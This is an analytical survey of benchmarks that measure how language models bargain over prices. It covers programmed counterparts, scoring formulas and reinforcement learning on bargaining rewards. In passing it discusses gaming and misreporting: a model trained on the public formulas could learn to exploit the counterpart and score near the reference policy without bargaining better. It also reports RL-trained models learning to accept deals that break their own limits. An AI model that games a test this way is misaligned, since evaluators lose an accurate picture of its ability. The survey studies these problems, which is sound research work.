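This is a problem for any ranking that gives each model a single number. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a leaderboard for ten games, including one in which players bargain over books, hats and basketballs that each player values differently. It uses Bradley–Terry ratings, which give each model a strength s and set the probability that model 1 beats model 2 at s₁/(s₁ + s₂). These ratings can rank models that have not all played each other equally often, but one strength per model cannot show that Qwen3-Max should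 buy and not sell. Counting wins also ignores the size of the gain, since a 51–49 split and a 95–5 split each count as one win, and it gives a model no credit for a deal that leaves both sides better off.

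## What can be learned from a programmed counterpart?

Researchers can avoid judging two models at once by programming the opponent themselves, as Lei did in PrefBench. Zhang and colleagues took the idea further in TERMS-Bench, released in May 2026. Formulas determine their counterpart's every price, acceptance and exit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then puts each move into words but cannot change it.

The researchers know the program's hidden traits and how it responds to any offer. They can therefore give every model the same 1,800 sessions, tell a model one of the traits to see whether that helps, and calculate how well an ideal player would have done.

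### How the program takes its turn

The program has three hidden traits: its limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Suppose it is selling the desk, with a cost of $60, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance. The rules allow prices from $20 to $120, a range of $100, which is the width in the main version of the test. The seller last asked for $90. In round four of ten, a buyer with a budget of $100 bids $70, as it did in the previous two rounds. The program then goes through three steps:

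1. It decides whether to accept. It never accepts a bid below its cost. For any other bid, it calculates a score, 6 × (bid − cost)/range + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round/10)), and accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The $70 bid scores 0.600 + 0.500 − 0.735 = 0.365, which gives a 59% chance of acceptance. In round ten, the same bid would have a 75% chance.
2. If it does not accept, it decides whether to leave. It can do this only from round five onward, and only if the bid is below its cost. A $50 bid would make it leave with a probability of 18% in round five, rising to 50% in round ten.
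3. Otherwise, it makes a counteroffer. It gives up a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit, equal to 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency for a neutral seller. Here that is 26% of $30, or $7.80, so the new price is $82.20. The program adds a little random noise, usually a dollar or two, but never goes above its last price or below its cost.

The formulas also respond to the buyer's recent bids. If the buyer had been raising its bid by $10 a round, this seller would give up only 21% of the distance and ask for $83.70. An aggressive seller in the toughest version of the program would stay at $90. Fast concessions never help the buyer. Holding firm usually makes a conciliatory seller more likely to accept and an aggressive one less likely. Any increase of less than a tenth of the price range counts as holding firm, which is a loose threshold when a typical bargaining zone is only about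 $25 wide.

A buyer can't work out the seller's cost from the first price, because the program randomly picks a hidden level of harshness for each session. For the desk, the first price could be anywhere from about $70 to $101.

### Six types of counterpart

Zhang and colleagues change the numbers in these formulas to create six types of counterpart. They never tell the tested model which type it is facing. Four of the types differ in whether the program reacts mildly or strongly to the model's bids and whether its messages give true clues about its stance. The last column shows how much of the surplus Claude Opus 4.7 obtained in sessions with a bargaining zone and ordinary urgency.

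| Type | Reaction to the model's bids | Clues in the wording | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.7's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | True | Reading hidden traits from prices and words | 61% |
| Taciturn | Mild | None | Reading them from prices alone | 68% |
| Expressive | Strong | True | Telling the program's traits from its reactions | 65% |
| Strategic | Strong | None | The same, without help from the wording | 65% |
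| Stochastic | Moderate, with large random price changes | Weak and noisy | Not reading too much into poor evidence | 69% |
| Adversarial | Very strong; 80% have an aggressive stance | Always tense and pressing | Withstanding pressure | 58% |

The true clues are quite informative. In the Candid and Expressive types, the program chooses a friendly tone 75% of the time if its stance is conciliatory, 25% if it is neutral and 2% if it is aggressive. All three stances are equally likely at the start, so a single friendly message should raise the probability of a conciliatory stance from 33% to 73%, if GPT-5.2's wording conveys that tone.

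The Stochastic type tests robustness less than it seems to, because its noise works in the model's favour. A seller's price can fall at random but can never go back up. Models often did well against this type, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that noise alone was not the models' problem. But the two slowest of the fixed bidding rules described below, which don't interpret anything, also got their best results against it.

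### Calculating the best possible play

To find out how much a model could have gained, Zhang and colleagues define a reference policy, the best way to play against the program. They calculate this policy by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last round, as backward induction does in games with a turn limit.

Suppose the buyer in the desk example knows the seller's traits, and the seller is asking for $70 in round ten. Accepting gains the buyer $30. Its best alternative is to bid exactly $60, which the seller accepts with a probability of 62%, for an average gain of $24.90. The buyer should therefore accept the $70 price.

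In round nine, the seller was asking for $73.50, and accepting would gain the buyer $26.50. A bid of $60 has a 60% chance of gaining $40, and if it fails, the buyer can still accept $70 in the next round and gain $30. The average gain from bidding $60 is 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 30 = $36, so the buyer should bid $60.

The actual reference policy does not know the traits. It keeps a probability for every combination of limit, urgency and stance, and updates them after each move. The value of bidding p is then an average over all the combinations:

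value of p = average of [A × gain at p + (1 − A) × (1 − W) × value of the next round]

A is the probability that the program accepts, and W is the probability that it leaves if it does not accept. Both depend on the traits, so the whole expression has to be computed for each combination of traits before averaging.

Unlike a language model, the policy is given the formulas, the type of counterpart and the tone the program selected, so it doesn't have to infer the tone from a message. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound.

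### How the 13 models did

In half of the 1,200 sessions with a bargaining zone, the counterpart was in more of a hurry than usual. Every model bought in half of its sessions and sold in the rest, and each side opened equally often. The researchers also ran three fixed rules, which move 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The table covers the sessions with a bargaining zone and counts failed negotiations as zero in the first and last columns.

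| Player | Share of the surplus | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Percentage of the reference policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 56.6% |
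| Fixed 30% rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 22.2% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 95% of the feasible deals and beat all three fixed rules. Among these models, deal rate was a poor predictor of rank. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest deal rate but obtained the smallest share of the surplus. GLM-5.1 got the best prices but lost its lead by missing about one deal in twenty.

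However, the fixed rules are easy to beat. Their offers were rarely good enough for the program to accept, so the 30% rule got 79% of its deals by accepting the program's price, and the 1% rule got nearly all of its deals that way. In 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's deals, the program accepted the model's price. The study didn't include a simple rule that tries to estimate the counterpart's limit and bid near it, so it can't show whether the models would beat one.

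The best models mostly started with an ambitious price and lowered it slowly. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling an item with a cost of $49.60 to a programmed buyer with a limit of $82.60. It offered the item at $88, then $83 and finally $79, which the buyer accepted, leaving the model with 89% of the surplus. In sessions where the model sold and made the first offer, GLM-5.1 bargained for an average of five rounds and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro for two. Their surplus shares were at least 75% and 55%, respectively.

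Another transcript shows how a model's manner can be misleading. GPT-5.4, selling an item with a cost of $17.80, lowered its price from $55 to $34.90 and then accepted $29.72. Zhang and colleagues use this session to illustrate a weak, accommodating style and report the model's share of the surplus as about zero. But the programmed buyer's limit was $29.70 to the nearest ten cents. The buyer had conceded all the way to that limit while the model was still making polite concessions, so the model got the entire surplus.

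TERMS-Bench also helps explain the sellers' advantage in the Yale tournament, where sellers always named the first price and took most of the surplus. In TERMS-Bench, each side opened equally often and the program used mirror-image formulas for buying and selling, but 12 of the 13 models still got a larger share in their deals as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7. Going first therefore can't fully explain the sellers' advantage. Models may more readily ask for a high price than offer a low one, though Zhang and colleagues could not rule out an effect of the allowed price range.

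### Did the wording distract the models?

All 13 models obtained less of the surplus from the two counterpart types with informative wording (Candid and Expressive) than from the two with uninformative wording (Taciturn and Strategic), although one would expect true clues about the counterpart's stance to help. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, with a median of 4.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic.

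The fixed rules cast doubt on part of this result. They ignore the messages, but the 1% and 10% rules also did 3 to 4 points worse against the types with informative wording. The 30% rule showed almost no difference. The sessions with informative wording were therefore probably somewhat harder for reasons other than the wording, perhaps because each type of counterpart had its own random draws of urgency, stance and opening harshness. The models' losses are still more consistent than those of the rules, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

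A second experiment gives better evidence that words matter. The researchers reran sessions with three of the models and removed all the counterpart's messages, leaving only its prices. Claude Opus 4.6's surplus share in deals rose from 68% to 72% and Grok 4.20's from 60% to 64%, while their deal rates hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini also improved slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The experiment shows that models bargained a little better without conversation, but not that true information had harmed them, because it removed pressing and noncommittal messages along with the informative ones.

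### What better information was worth

On each turn, the models could also report what they believed about the program's limit, urgency and stance. Their estimates of the stance were poor. Zhang and colleagues score these estimates from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Assigning a probability of one third to each stance would always score 0.333. The ten models with detailed figures scored between 0.324 and 0.364, and seven of them did worse than this uninformed guess.

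The estimates also did not improve as the session went on. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the easy sessions end first. The averages for later rounds cover only the sessions still open, which may be the ones where estimating is hardest for a model.

Good estimates did not guarantee good prices. Grok 4.20 had the lowest overall error but came ninth in its share of the surplus. To find out whether better information would help, the researchers ran the same kind of session under three conditions:

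- The model receives only the usual prices and messages and has to infer the traits.
- It also receives the correct probabilities, calculated from the program's formulas: an average and a likely range for the limit, an estimate of urgency and a probability for each stance.
- It learns the program's actual limit, urgency and stance.

The difference between a model's usual gain and the reference policy's gain can be divided into three parts, which Zhang and colleagues call inference, uncertainty and control. If a buyer normally gains $20, gains $22 with the correct probabilities and $27 when told the traits, and the reference policy gains $30, then inference accounts for 20% of the $10 difference, uncertainty for 50% and control for 30%. The shares add up to 100%, so the third can be calculated from the other two.

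| Model | Gained from the correct probabilities | Further gain from knowing the traits | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The correct probabilities did little to help any of the four models and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse, but knowing the actual traits helped the three stronger models a great deal. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even then, so its main problem was deciding what to do.

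In the table, Claude Opus 4.7, when given the traits, did better than the reference policy, which is supposed to be the best possible player. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to approximations in their calculation, which considers only a limited set of possible traits. A more basic reason is that the reference policy works from probabilities, so a model given the actual traits has better information. The last column therefore combines what a model loses by playing less well with what it gains from that information, so a remaining difference of zero, like Grok 4.20's, does not prove that the model played perfectly.

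The approximation could also explain why the correct probabilities helped so little. In the published specification, the possible limits are 50 apart, so a price range of 100 would contain only two or three of them. That spacing may be a misprint, because the estimate of about 300 combinations of traits in the same appendix implies around 20 possible limits. If it isn't, the "correct" probabilities contained very little information about the limit, which the models most needed to know.

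### Does the test reward bargaining or a fit with one formula?

The main objection to a programmed counterpart is that a player may score well only because its strategy suits the program. The published formulas make this easy to check. Suppose a buyer knows that the neutral seller's cost is $60 and bids $60 in every round. The seller gains nothing at that price, but has a 30% chance of accepting in the first round and a 62% chance in the last. Over ten rounds, the buyer gets a deal, and the whole $40 surplus, 99.9% of the time. Against an aggressive seller of the Adversarial type with the same urgency, the buyer would still succeed about 96% of the time.

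People often refuse offers that leave them with almost nothing, and a real seller might stop listening after hearing the same bid nine times. The program can't take offense, and it can't leave while the bid covers its cost. This explains why learning the exact limit was so valuable to the stronger models. It also means that few people could expect to do as well against a real opponent as the reference policy, which obtains about 90% of the surplus.

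Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They describe the reference policy as the best play for their particular simulator, "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation," and use it only for comparisons within the test. This is a fair answer to anyone who would read 76% of the reference as 76% of perfect bargaining, but the ranking of the models still depends on the same formulas. The website for *TERMS-Bench* describes the counterpart as penalising fast concessions and rewarding rigidity, so a model that habitually concedes slowly will do well against it whether or not the model has inferred anything about its opponent.

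The six types are a limited check, since they all use the same formulas with different numbers. A model that does well against all six could still fail against a seller who refuses to trade for less than a 10% profit. Programs with different rules, like the four in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, would be a stronger check.

The test with real products has the same limitation, because Zhang and colleagues changed the prices and added product information but kept the counterpart's formulas. They ran 11 of the models on this Amazon version, and the ranking correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the main version. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, with 71% of the surplus, and GPT-4o-mini stayed last, with 9%. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60% to 49%. The correlation supports the researchers' conclusion that the ranking does not depend on artificial prices.

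Under those formulas, a higher bid within the bargaining zone barely improves the buyer's chance of acceptance when the prices come from Amazon. The program judges a bid by its distance from the limit as a fraction of the allowed price range. The bargaining zone typically covers 25% of that range in the main version, but only 1.3% in the Amazon version. If the buyer raises its bid from the neutral seller's cost to its own full budget in round four, the chance of acceptance rises from 44% to 78% in the main version, but only from 44% to 46% in the Amazon version. The best strategy with Amazon prices is therefore to find the seller's limit and keep bidding it.

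Models could also find an acceptable price more easily in the Amazon version, because the public reference price lies inside every bargaining zone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models made better use of this price, which would also be sensible in a real shop.

A programmed counterpart is still better than a single language model for finding out why a player failed. ChatGPT's willingness to sell below cost distorted the results of AmazonHistoryPrice, but nobody could have found that weakness by reading the test's rules. With TERMS-Bench, readers can find the program's weaknesses in its formulas and calculate their effects. The program also behaves consistently. In sessions where the model was the seller and made the first offer, the counterpart's average second-round price differed by less than a dollar between most of the 13 models, so later differences came mainly from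 the models' own bids.

The objection becomes more serious if developers train models on the test. The 13 models in the paper didn't know the formulas and couldn't learn them from one session to the next, so any fit with the program came from their general habits. But the formulas are public, and a model would soon learn from thousands of practice sessions to bid near the counterpart's limit and repeat itself. Its score could then approach the reference policy's even if it bargained no better with people.

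## How is a session scored, and what does a model learn from the score?

When developers train a model on a bargaining test, the model learns whatever raises its score, whether or not that is good bargaining. Even without training, the choice of scoring method can determine which model looks best.

### Four rankings of the same ten sessions

In this invented example, three buyers, A, B and C, bargain with the same sellers in ten sessions. Seven sessions are over the desk, which costs the seller $60, and the buyer has a budget of $100. One session is over a sofa. In the last two, the desk costs the seller $100 and the buyer has only $60, so there is no bargaining zone.

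| Sessions | Item | Cost | Budget | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Desk | $60 | $100 | $90 | $76 | $68 |
| 4–7 | Desk | $60 | $100 | $90 | $76 | No deal |
| 8 | Sofa | $600 | $1,200 | $1,050 | No deal | $720 |
| 9–10 | Desk, no zone | $100 | $60 | $80 | No deal | No deal |

Four common measures put the buyers in four different orders:

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
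|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate, all ten sessions | 100% | 70% | 40% | A, B, C |
| Surplus share in deals with a zone | 25% | 60% | 80% | C, B, A |
| Surplus share with a zone, counting failures as zero | 25% | 52.5% | 40% | B, C, A |
| Total profit | $180 | $168 | $576 | C, A, B |

The deal rate rewards agreement at any price. Buyer A ranks first on it partly because it bought two desks for $20 more than its budget. The surplus share in completed deals rewards hard bargaining but leaves out the deals lost because of it. Buyer C would still rank first on this measure if it had closed only one deal and got 80% of the surplus.

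Counting failures as zero rewards a balance between good prices and closed deals, and B does best on this measure. The measure covers only sessions with a bargaining zone, so it should be reported with a violation rate to show A's two bad purchases. Total profit is closest to what a buyer's owner cares about, but a single expensive item can dominate it. Without the sofa, B would lead with $168, against $96 for C and $30 for A.

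The order changes in real results too. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the Amazon products, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without reasoning took 40% of the surplus in its deals, and Kimi K2 Thinking took 37%. But Kimi closed 91% of the feasible deals and gpt-oss-120b only 78%, so Kimi had the higher average score per session, 0.34 against 0.29.

### When the cost and the budget nearly meet

AmazonHistoryPrice adds up normalised profits, each of which is the profit divided by the gap between budget and cost. Dividing by the gap prevents expensive products from dominating the total, but products with a tiny gap can dominate it instead. *The Stackelberg Speaker* still used this total in October 2025.

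Suppose an item costs the seller $99, the buyer has $100, and they agree on $110:

- buyer: (100 − 110) / 1 = −10
- seller: (110 − 99) / 1 = +11

The buyer would have to win the whole surplus in ten other sessions to make up for this one. The seller's score of +11 is just as misleading, because it represents a profit of only $11.

The problem is worst when the budget equals the cost, in which case Xia and colleagues create a tiny gap between the two. If that gap were one cent, overspending by $10 would score about −1,000.

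Liu and colleagues limit every score to between −1 and 1. This prevents extreme values, but in the $99–$100 session, paying $101 and paying $110 would both score −1. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* instead divides the seller's profit by the list price minus the cost, which doesn't shrink with the surplus. However, the score is then no longer a share of the surplus.

### Leaving out malformed sessions

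Suppose buyer C's four failed desk sessions ended because it wrote commands that the software couldn't read. If the researchers drop those sessions, C's average surplus share rises from 40% to 80%, even under a rule that counts failures as zero. C then moves from second place to first because its unreadable commands no longer lower its score.

AmazonHistoryPrice drops invalid sessions. In the valid sessions with a bargaining zone, Mixtral-8x7B closed 32% of the deals as a buyer and GPT-4 closed 38%. If we count invalid sessions as failures, GPT-4's rate falls to 34% and Mixtral's falls to 17%, because Mixtral completed only about half of its sessions in the required format.

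Liu and colleagues instead score a formatting error as −1, the same as an offer over budget. Unreliable models then gain nothing from their errors, but a low average could come from either bad bargaining or bad formatting. It is clearer to report the share of malformed sessions separately and count them as failures in the main score.

### How much should a bad deal cost?

In AmazonHistoryPrice, buyer A overspends in both sessions without a bargaining zone and scores −0.5 in each. Its eight other deals score 0.25 each, so its total is still +1.

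The formal definition in the Yale test, by contrast, values any limit violation at minus infinity. A model that breaks its limit once in 10,000 sessions would therefore have the same average, minus infinity, as a model that breaks it every time. In practice, Bergemann and colleagues report how often each model breaks its limit and calculate surplus shares only from deals that respect both limits.

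A separate violation rate works well for comparing models, but training needs a single number, so researchers have to decide how much a violation should offset good bargaining.

### AgoraBench: a score fitted to people's choices

Shoppers care about more than price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a score fitted to people's answers about which of two negotiations they preferred. The paper's test, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, some with a choice of several similar products. The seller's first price is always above the buyer's budget.

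The 180 participants were online workers. Some pairs of negotiations differed in the price of the same item, while others involved different items. From the choices, the researchers estimated weights for three quantities:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Negotiation power is the fraction of the seller's initial margin that the buyer bargains away, calculated as (first ask − price)/(first ask − cost). The acquisition ratio measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted. A program converts both product texts into lists of numbers and compares them, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

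Suppose the desk's seller first asks $120 and the buyer pays $75. The surplus share is 0.625, the negotiation power is 45/60 = 0.75, and the acquisition ratio is 1, so MERIT is 2.40. If the seller had started at $200 and come down to the same $75, MERIT would be 2.53. The buyer scores higher for the same purchase because the seller's opening price was higher.

MERIT predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement probably comes mostly from the pairs with different items. When the item and the first ask are the same, surplus share and negotiation power both fall steadily as the price rises, so MERIT and profit rank the deals in the same order.

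The large weight on getting the right product also makes MERIT a poor measure of whether a buyer stays within its budget. If the buyer pays $105 for the desk, $5 over budget, and the surplus share can't go below zero, MERIT is still about 1.33. If a failed session scores zero, the buyer scores much higher by overspending than by leaving.

Oh and colleagues also used the score to improve models. They put MERIT in the buyer's prompt, which led the buyer to guess the seller's cost and estimate the score of a possible deal. In another version, they trained gpt-oss-20b on the negotiations people preferred. The table shows that model's results as a buyer against DeepSeek-V3.2, with the average MERIT first and the deal rate in brackets.

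| Version of gpt-oss-20b | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.33 (89%) | 0.99 (65%) |
| MERIT in the prompt | 1.41 (91%) | 1.41 (87%) |
| Trained on preferred negotiations | 1.33 (90%) | 1.46 (93%) |

The large gains with several products come mainly from closing more deals. If failures count as zero, the trained model averaged 1.57 per deal, only slightly above the 1.51 with the ordinary prompt.

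The researchers also tried OG-Narrator, the rising schedule of bids that had done very well against ChatGPT. With one product, it closed only 6% of deals for gpt-oss-20b, because DeepSeek-V3.2 quickly walked away.

### AgenticPay: a score based on both sides' gains

In a test over price alone, one side's gain from a better price is the other side's loss. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a test in which the terms of the contract can increase the two sides' combined gain. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some have one buyer and one seller, and others have several buyers, sellers or products. Each offer is a complete contract with a price and terms such as delivery speed, and both sides must submit the same contract to make a deal.

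Suppose delivery of the desk is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. Including delivery raises the total gain from $40 to $60. If r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible total, a deal in round t scores:

GlobalScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s)

The product of the two gains comes from Nash's bargaining solution. The score is 100 if the parties immediately agree on the best possible terms and split the gain equally.

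| Contract in round 1 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 without delivery | $20 | $20 | 56 |
| $90 with delivery | $40 | $20 | 91 |
| $70 with delivery | $60 | $0 | 20 |

The third contract creates as much value as the second and is the best for the buyer, but it gets the lowest score. GlobalScore therefore measures how well a pair of models serves both sides, not how well either model serves its owner. AgenticPay also scores each side separately, and the buyer would get 100 for the third contract.

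Each model played both roles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average GlobalScore, 42.3, ahead of GPT-5.4 (35.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (34.8). The contracts they agreed on created an average of 57% to 67% of the possible gain, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the models can reach agreements but struggle to find the trades that would make both sides better off.

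The ranking depends on details of the score. Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on both the product and the sum of the two sides' gains, but GPT-5.4 had the higher GlobalScore because it ran out of time less often (3% of tasks against 8%) and finished about two rounds sooner on average. Its lead of 0.8 points is smaller than the usual variation between runs. When the researchers rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns for the service terms, Claude overtook even Gemini on the product of the gains.

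AgenticPay only lightly penalizes a deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal. Such a deal scores −15 × (1 − 0.99^19), or about −2.6 points, the same as running out of time.

### What two Qwen models learned in the Yale test

Bergemann and colleagues used the Yale test to train two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate the moves DeepSeek-R1 had made when bargaining with itself. Then, in the reinforcement learning stage, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and learned from a reward.

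For each item and pair of limits, the model made eight attempts. The training compared each attempt's reward R with the average of the eight:

advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

Moves from attempts with a positive advantage became more likely, and moves from attempts with a negative one became less likely. The reward had four parts:

R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

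- **Format:** the share of the model's messages that contain a readable block of commands.
- **Execution:** the share of those blocks that run without an error.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the model neither accepts a worse deal than one it refused earlier nor proposes worse terms than ones already rejected, 0.5 if it does one of these, and 0 if it does both.
- **Utility:** the surplus share if there is a deal, and 0 if there is no deal or the model breaks its own limit.

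Each part is at most 1, so the maximum reward is 2.5. The researchers gave a score of zero to sessions that became too long for the model to process, because dropping them would have biased the training towards short negotiations.

They then tested each version in 400 sessions with a bargaining zone and 400 without, in each role and against each of two counterparts. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 in sessions with a zone. Each cell gives the deal rate, the surplus share in deals, and their product in brackets.

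| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22% (16%) | 86%, 41% (35%) | 70%, 20% (14%) |
| 8B seller | 80%, 33% (26%) | 70%, 61% (43%) | 78%, 32% (25%) |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23% (23%) | 72%, 45% (32%) | 96%, 22% (21%) |
| 14B seller | 97%, 39% (38%) | 49%, 58% (29%) | 99%, 40% (40%) |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases but lowered the deal rate in three of the four rows. The 8B buyer had bargained so poorly before training that imitation improved both its surplus share and its deal rate. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the models had not trained against.

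Imitation helped most when there was little room to bargain. In the fifth of sessions with the lowest budgets, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%.

The product in brackets approximates the average surplus share with failures counted as zero, the measure the researchers use to rank models in their tournament. On this measure, the models were best after imitation alone in three of the four rows, and in six of eight with o3-mini included. The 14B seller was the exception against both counterparts, because it lost about half its deals after imitation.

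### Did the reward cause the reversal?

Bergemann and colleagues blame the utility part of the reward, which is zero both for a sensible exit and for a deal that breaks the model's own limit. When the desk costs the seller $100 and the buyer has only $60, a seller that quits and a seller that accepts $80 can both earn 1.5 points for format, execution and consistency, and nothing for utility. If all eight attempts earn 1.5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which choice was right. In other sessions, closing a deal can earn more than leaving. From this, the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to close deals, including bad ones.

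The 8B seller's violation rates support this. In no-zone sessions against o3-mini, it sold at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. But the 14B seller had the same reward, and its rate never exceeded 0.25%.

The diagnosis explains the lost surplus less well. The reward was higher for good deals than for poor ones, because utility rises with the surplus share. After imitation, the 14B buyer earned an average utility of about 0.32 in sessions with a zone against GPT-4.1. A quick deal at 22% of the surplus would earn only 0.22, which is below that average, so other things equal, the training should have discouraged it. Instead, reinforcement learning moved the buyer towards such deals, and its average utility fell to 0.21. A penalty for violations might fix the 8B seller's bad deals without restoring the lost surplus.

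Oddly, the models also ended up close to where they had started. Of the 16 deal rates and surplus shares against the two counterparts, 14 were within about two percentage points of their values before any training. The paper also reports that limit violations fell from over 30% to under 5% during reinforcement learning. But the imitation-trained models that entered this stage broke their own limits in at most 1.25% of test sessions. Either the training sessions differed from the tests, or reinforcement learning may not have built on the imitation training as intended, and the paper does not establish which.

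### A reward that penalises overspending

Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AgenticPay, showed that reinforcement learning can improve prices and deal rates together. They trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer with no imitation stage. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus for a deal within budget, 0 for leaving, and −1 for overspending or a formatting error.

| Qwen3-30B as buyer | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Over-budget rate |
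|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| After training | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |

The model learned to stay within its budget in the first few updates. It also learned to open low, but in updates 12 to 20 its bids were so low that sellers kept refusing them and its deal rate fell. It then raised its opening bids slightly and recovered the lost deals. From update 30, it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the feasible deals. With a budget of $56 for the cologne, the untrained model had opened at $50, while the trained model opened at $10 and bought it for $30.

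The researchers attribute the improvement in the last stage to persuasion, since the conversations grew longer and the messages more insistent. They did not test the trained buyer without its messages, so better-timed bids could also explain the improvement.

Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in its training, the trained buyer closed fewer feasible deals than a GPT-5.4 buyer did (75% vs. 91%) but had a higher average score (0.41 vs. 0.18). The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The two figures can't both be right, because the average score also includes the quarter of sessions that ended without a deal, which count as zero. If the average is correct, the share in completed deals must be at least 0.54.

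In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a similar penalty reduced the trained seller's rate of pricing below cost from 15% to zero.

Neither result proves that a penalty would have worked for the Yale models. Liu and colleagues also used a larger model, trained it in only one role and had the software stop the seller from going below its cost. A clearer test would add a penalty to the Yale reward and change nothing else. Bergemann and colleagues propose adding such a penalty, using more varied counterparts, and training the model to respect its limit before training it to maximise surplus.

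## Do the results hold when the rules, the people or the setting change?

A score from a bargaining test comes from one set of rules, one counterpart and an item that nobody really owns. Someone who wants a model to sell a bicycle or buy a house needs to know whether the result would hold under other conditions. Researchers have studied this by varying the rules, comparing models with people, and letting agents trade real belongings.

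### 576 versions of the same sale

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 language models play about 80,000 games in *GLEE* to measure how much the rules matter, using 1,320 combinations of rules and numbers. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025. About 33,000 of the games are sales in which the buyer and seller take turns making offers, and these games come in 576 versions. The seller's cost and the buyer's budget are each 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times a base amount of $100, $10,000 or $1 million.

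The versions differ in whether each side knows the other's limit (the buyer's budget or the seller's cost), how long the session can last, and whether the players can attach written messages to their offers. The main measure, efficiency, is the share of sessions that end correctly. A session ends correctly if the players reach a deal that respects both limits, or if there is no sale when the buyer's budget is no higher than the seller's cost. The table shows the difference in percentage points from the simplest version, in which the seller names one price without knowing the buyer's budget. The margin of error is 1.7 points.

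| Length of session | Limits hidden, no messages | Limits hidden, messages | Limits known, no messages | Limits known, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offer | 0 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +5.5 |
| Ten rounds | +9.2 | +8.3 | +16.7 | +16.3 |
| Long, end unknown | +5.5 | +4.1 | +17.4 | +17.3 |

Knowing the limits raised efficiency by 7 to 13 points, and allowing ten rounds instead of one offer raised it by 9 to 11 points. Messages never raised efficiency, which is consistent with Liang and Xu's supply contracts, where removing messages hardly changed the deal rate or the split.

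Shapira and colleagues conclude that longer sessions consistently improve the outcome, but in their figures, going from ten rounds to a long session with no announced end lowered efficiency by about 4 points. Knowing the deadline may push players to settle, though the sessions in this comparison also differ in length.

Efficiency rewards sensible refusals as well as deals. In 10 of the 16 combinations of cost and budget, the buyer's budget is no higher than the seller's cost. If all combinations are equally common, two players who refused every offer would score 62.5%. The figures therefore can't show whether models that knew the limits closed more good deals or avoided more bad ones.

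The rules hardly affected fairness, which stayed within 2.5 points across all the versions. But the measure is not very sensitive. The score is 1 − 4 × ((price − midpoint)/base amount)², where the midpoint is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, and a session without a deal scores 1. If the base amount is $100, the desk costs the seller $100 and the buyer has $120, a price of $120 gives the seller the entire surplus but still scores 0.96.

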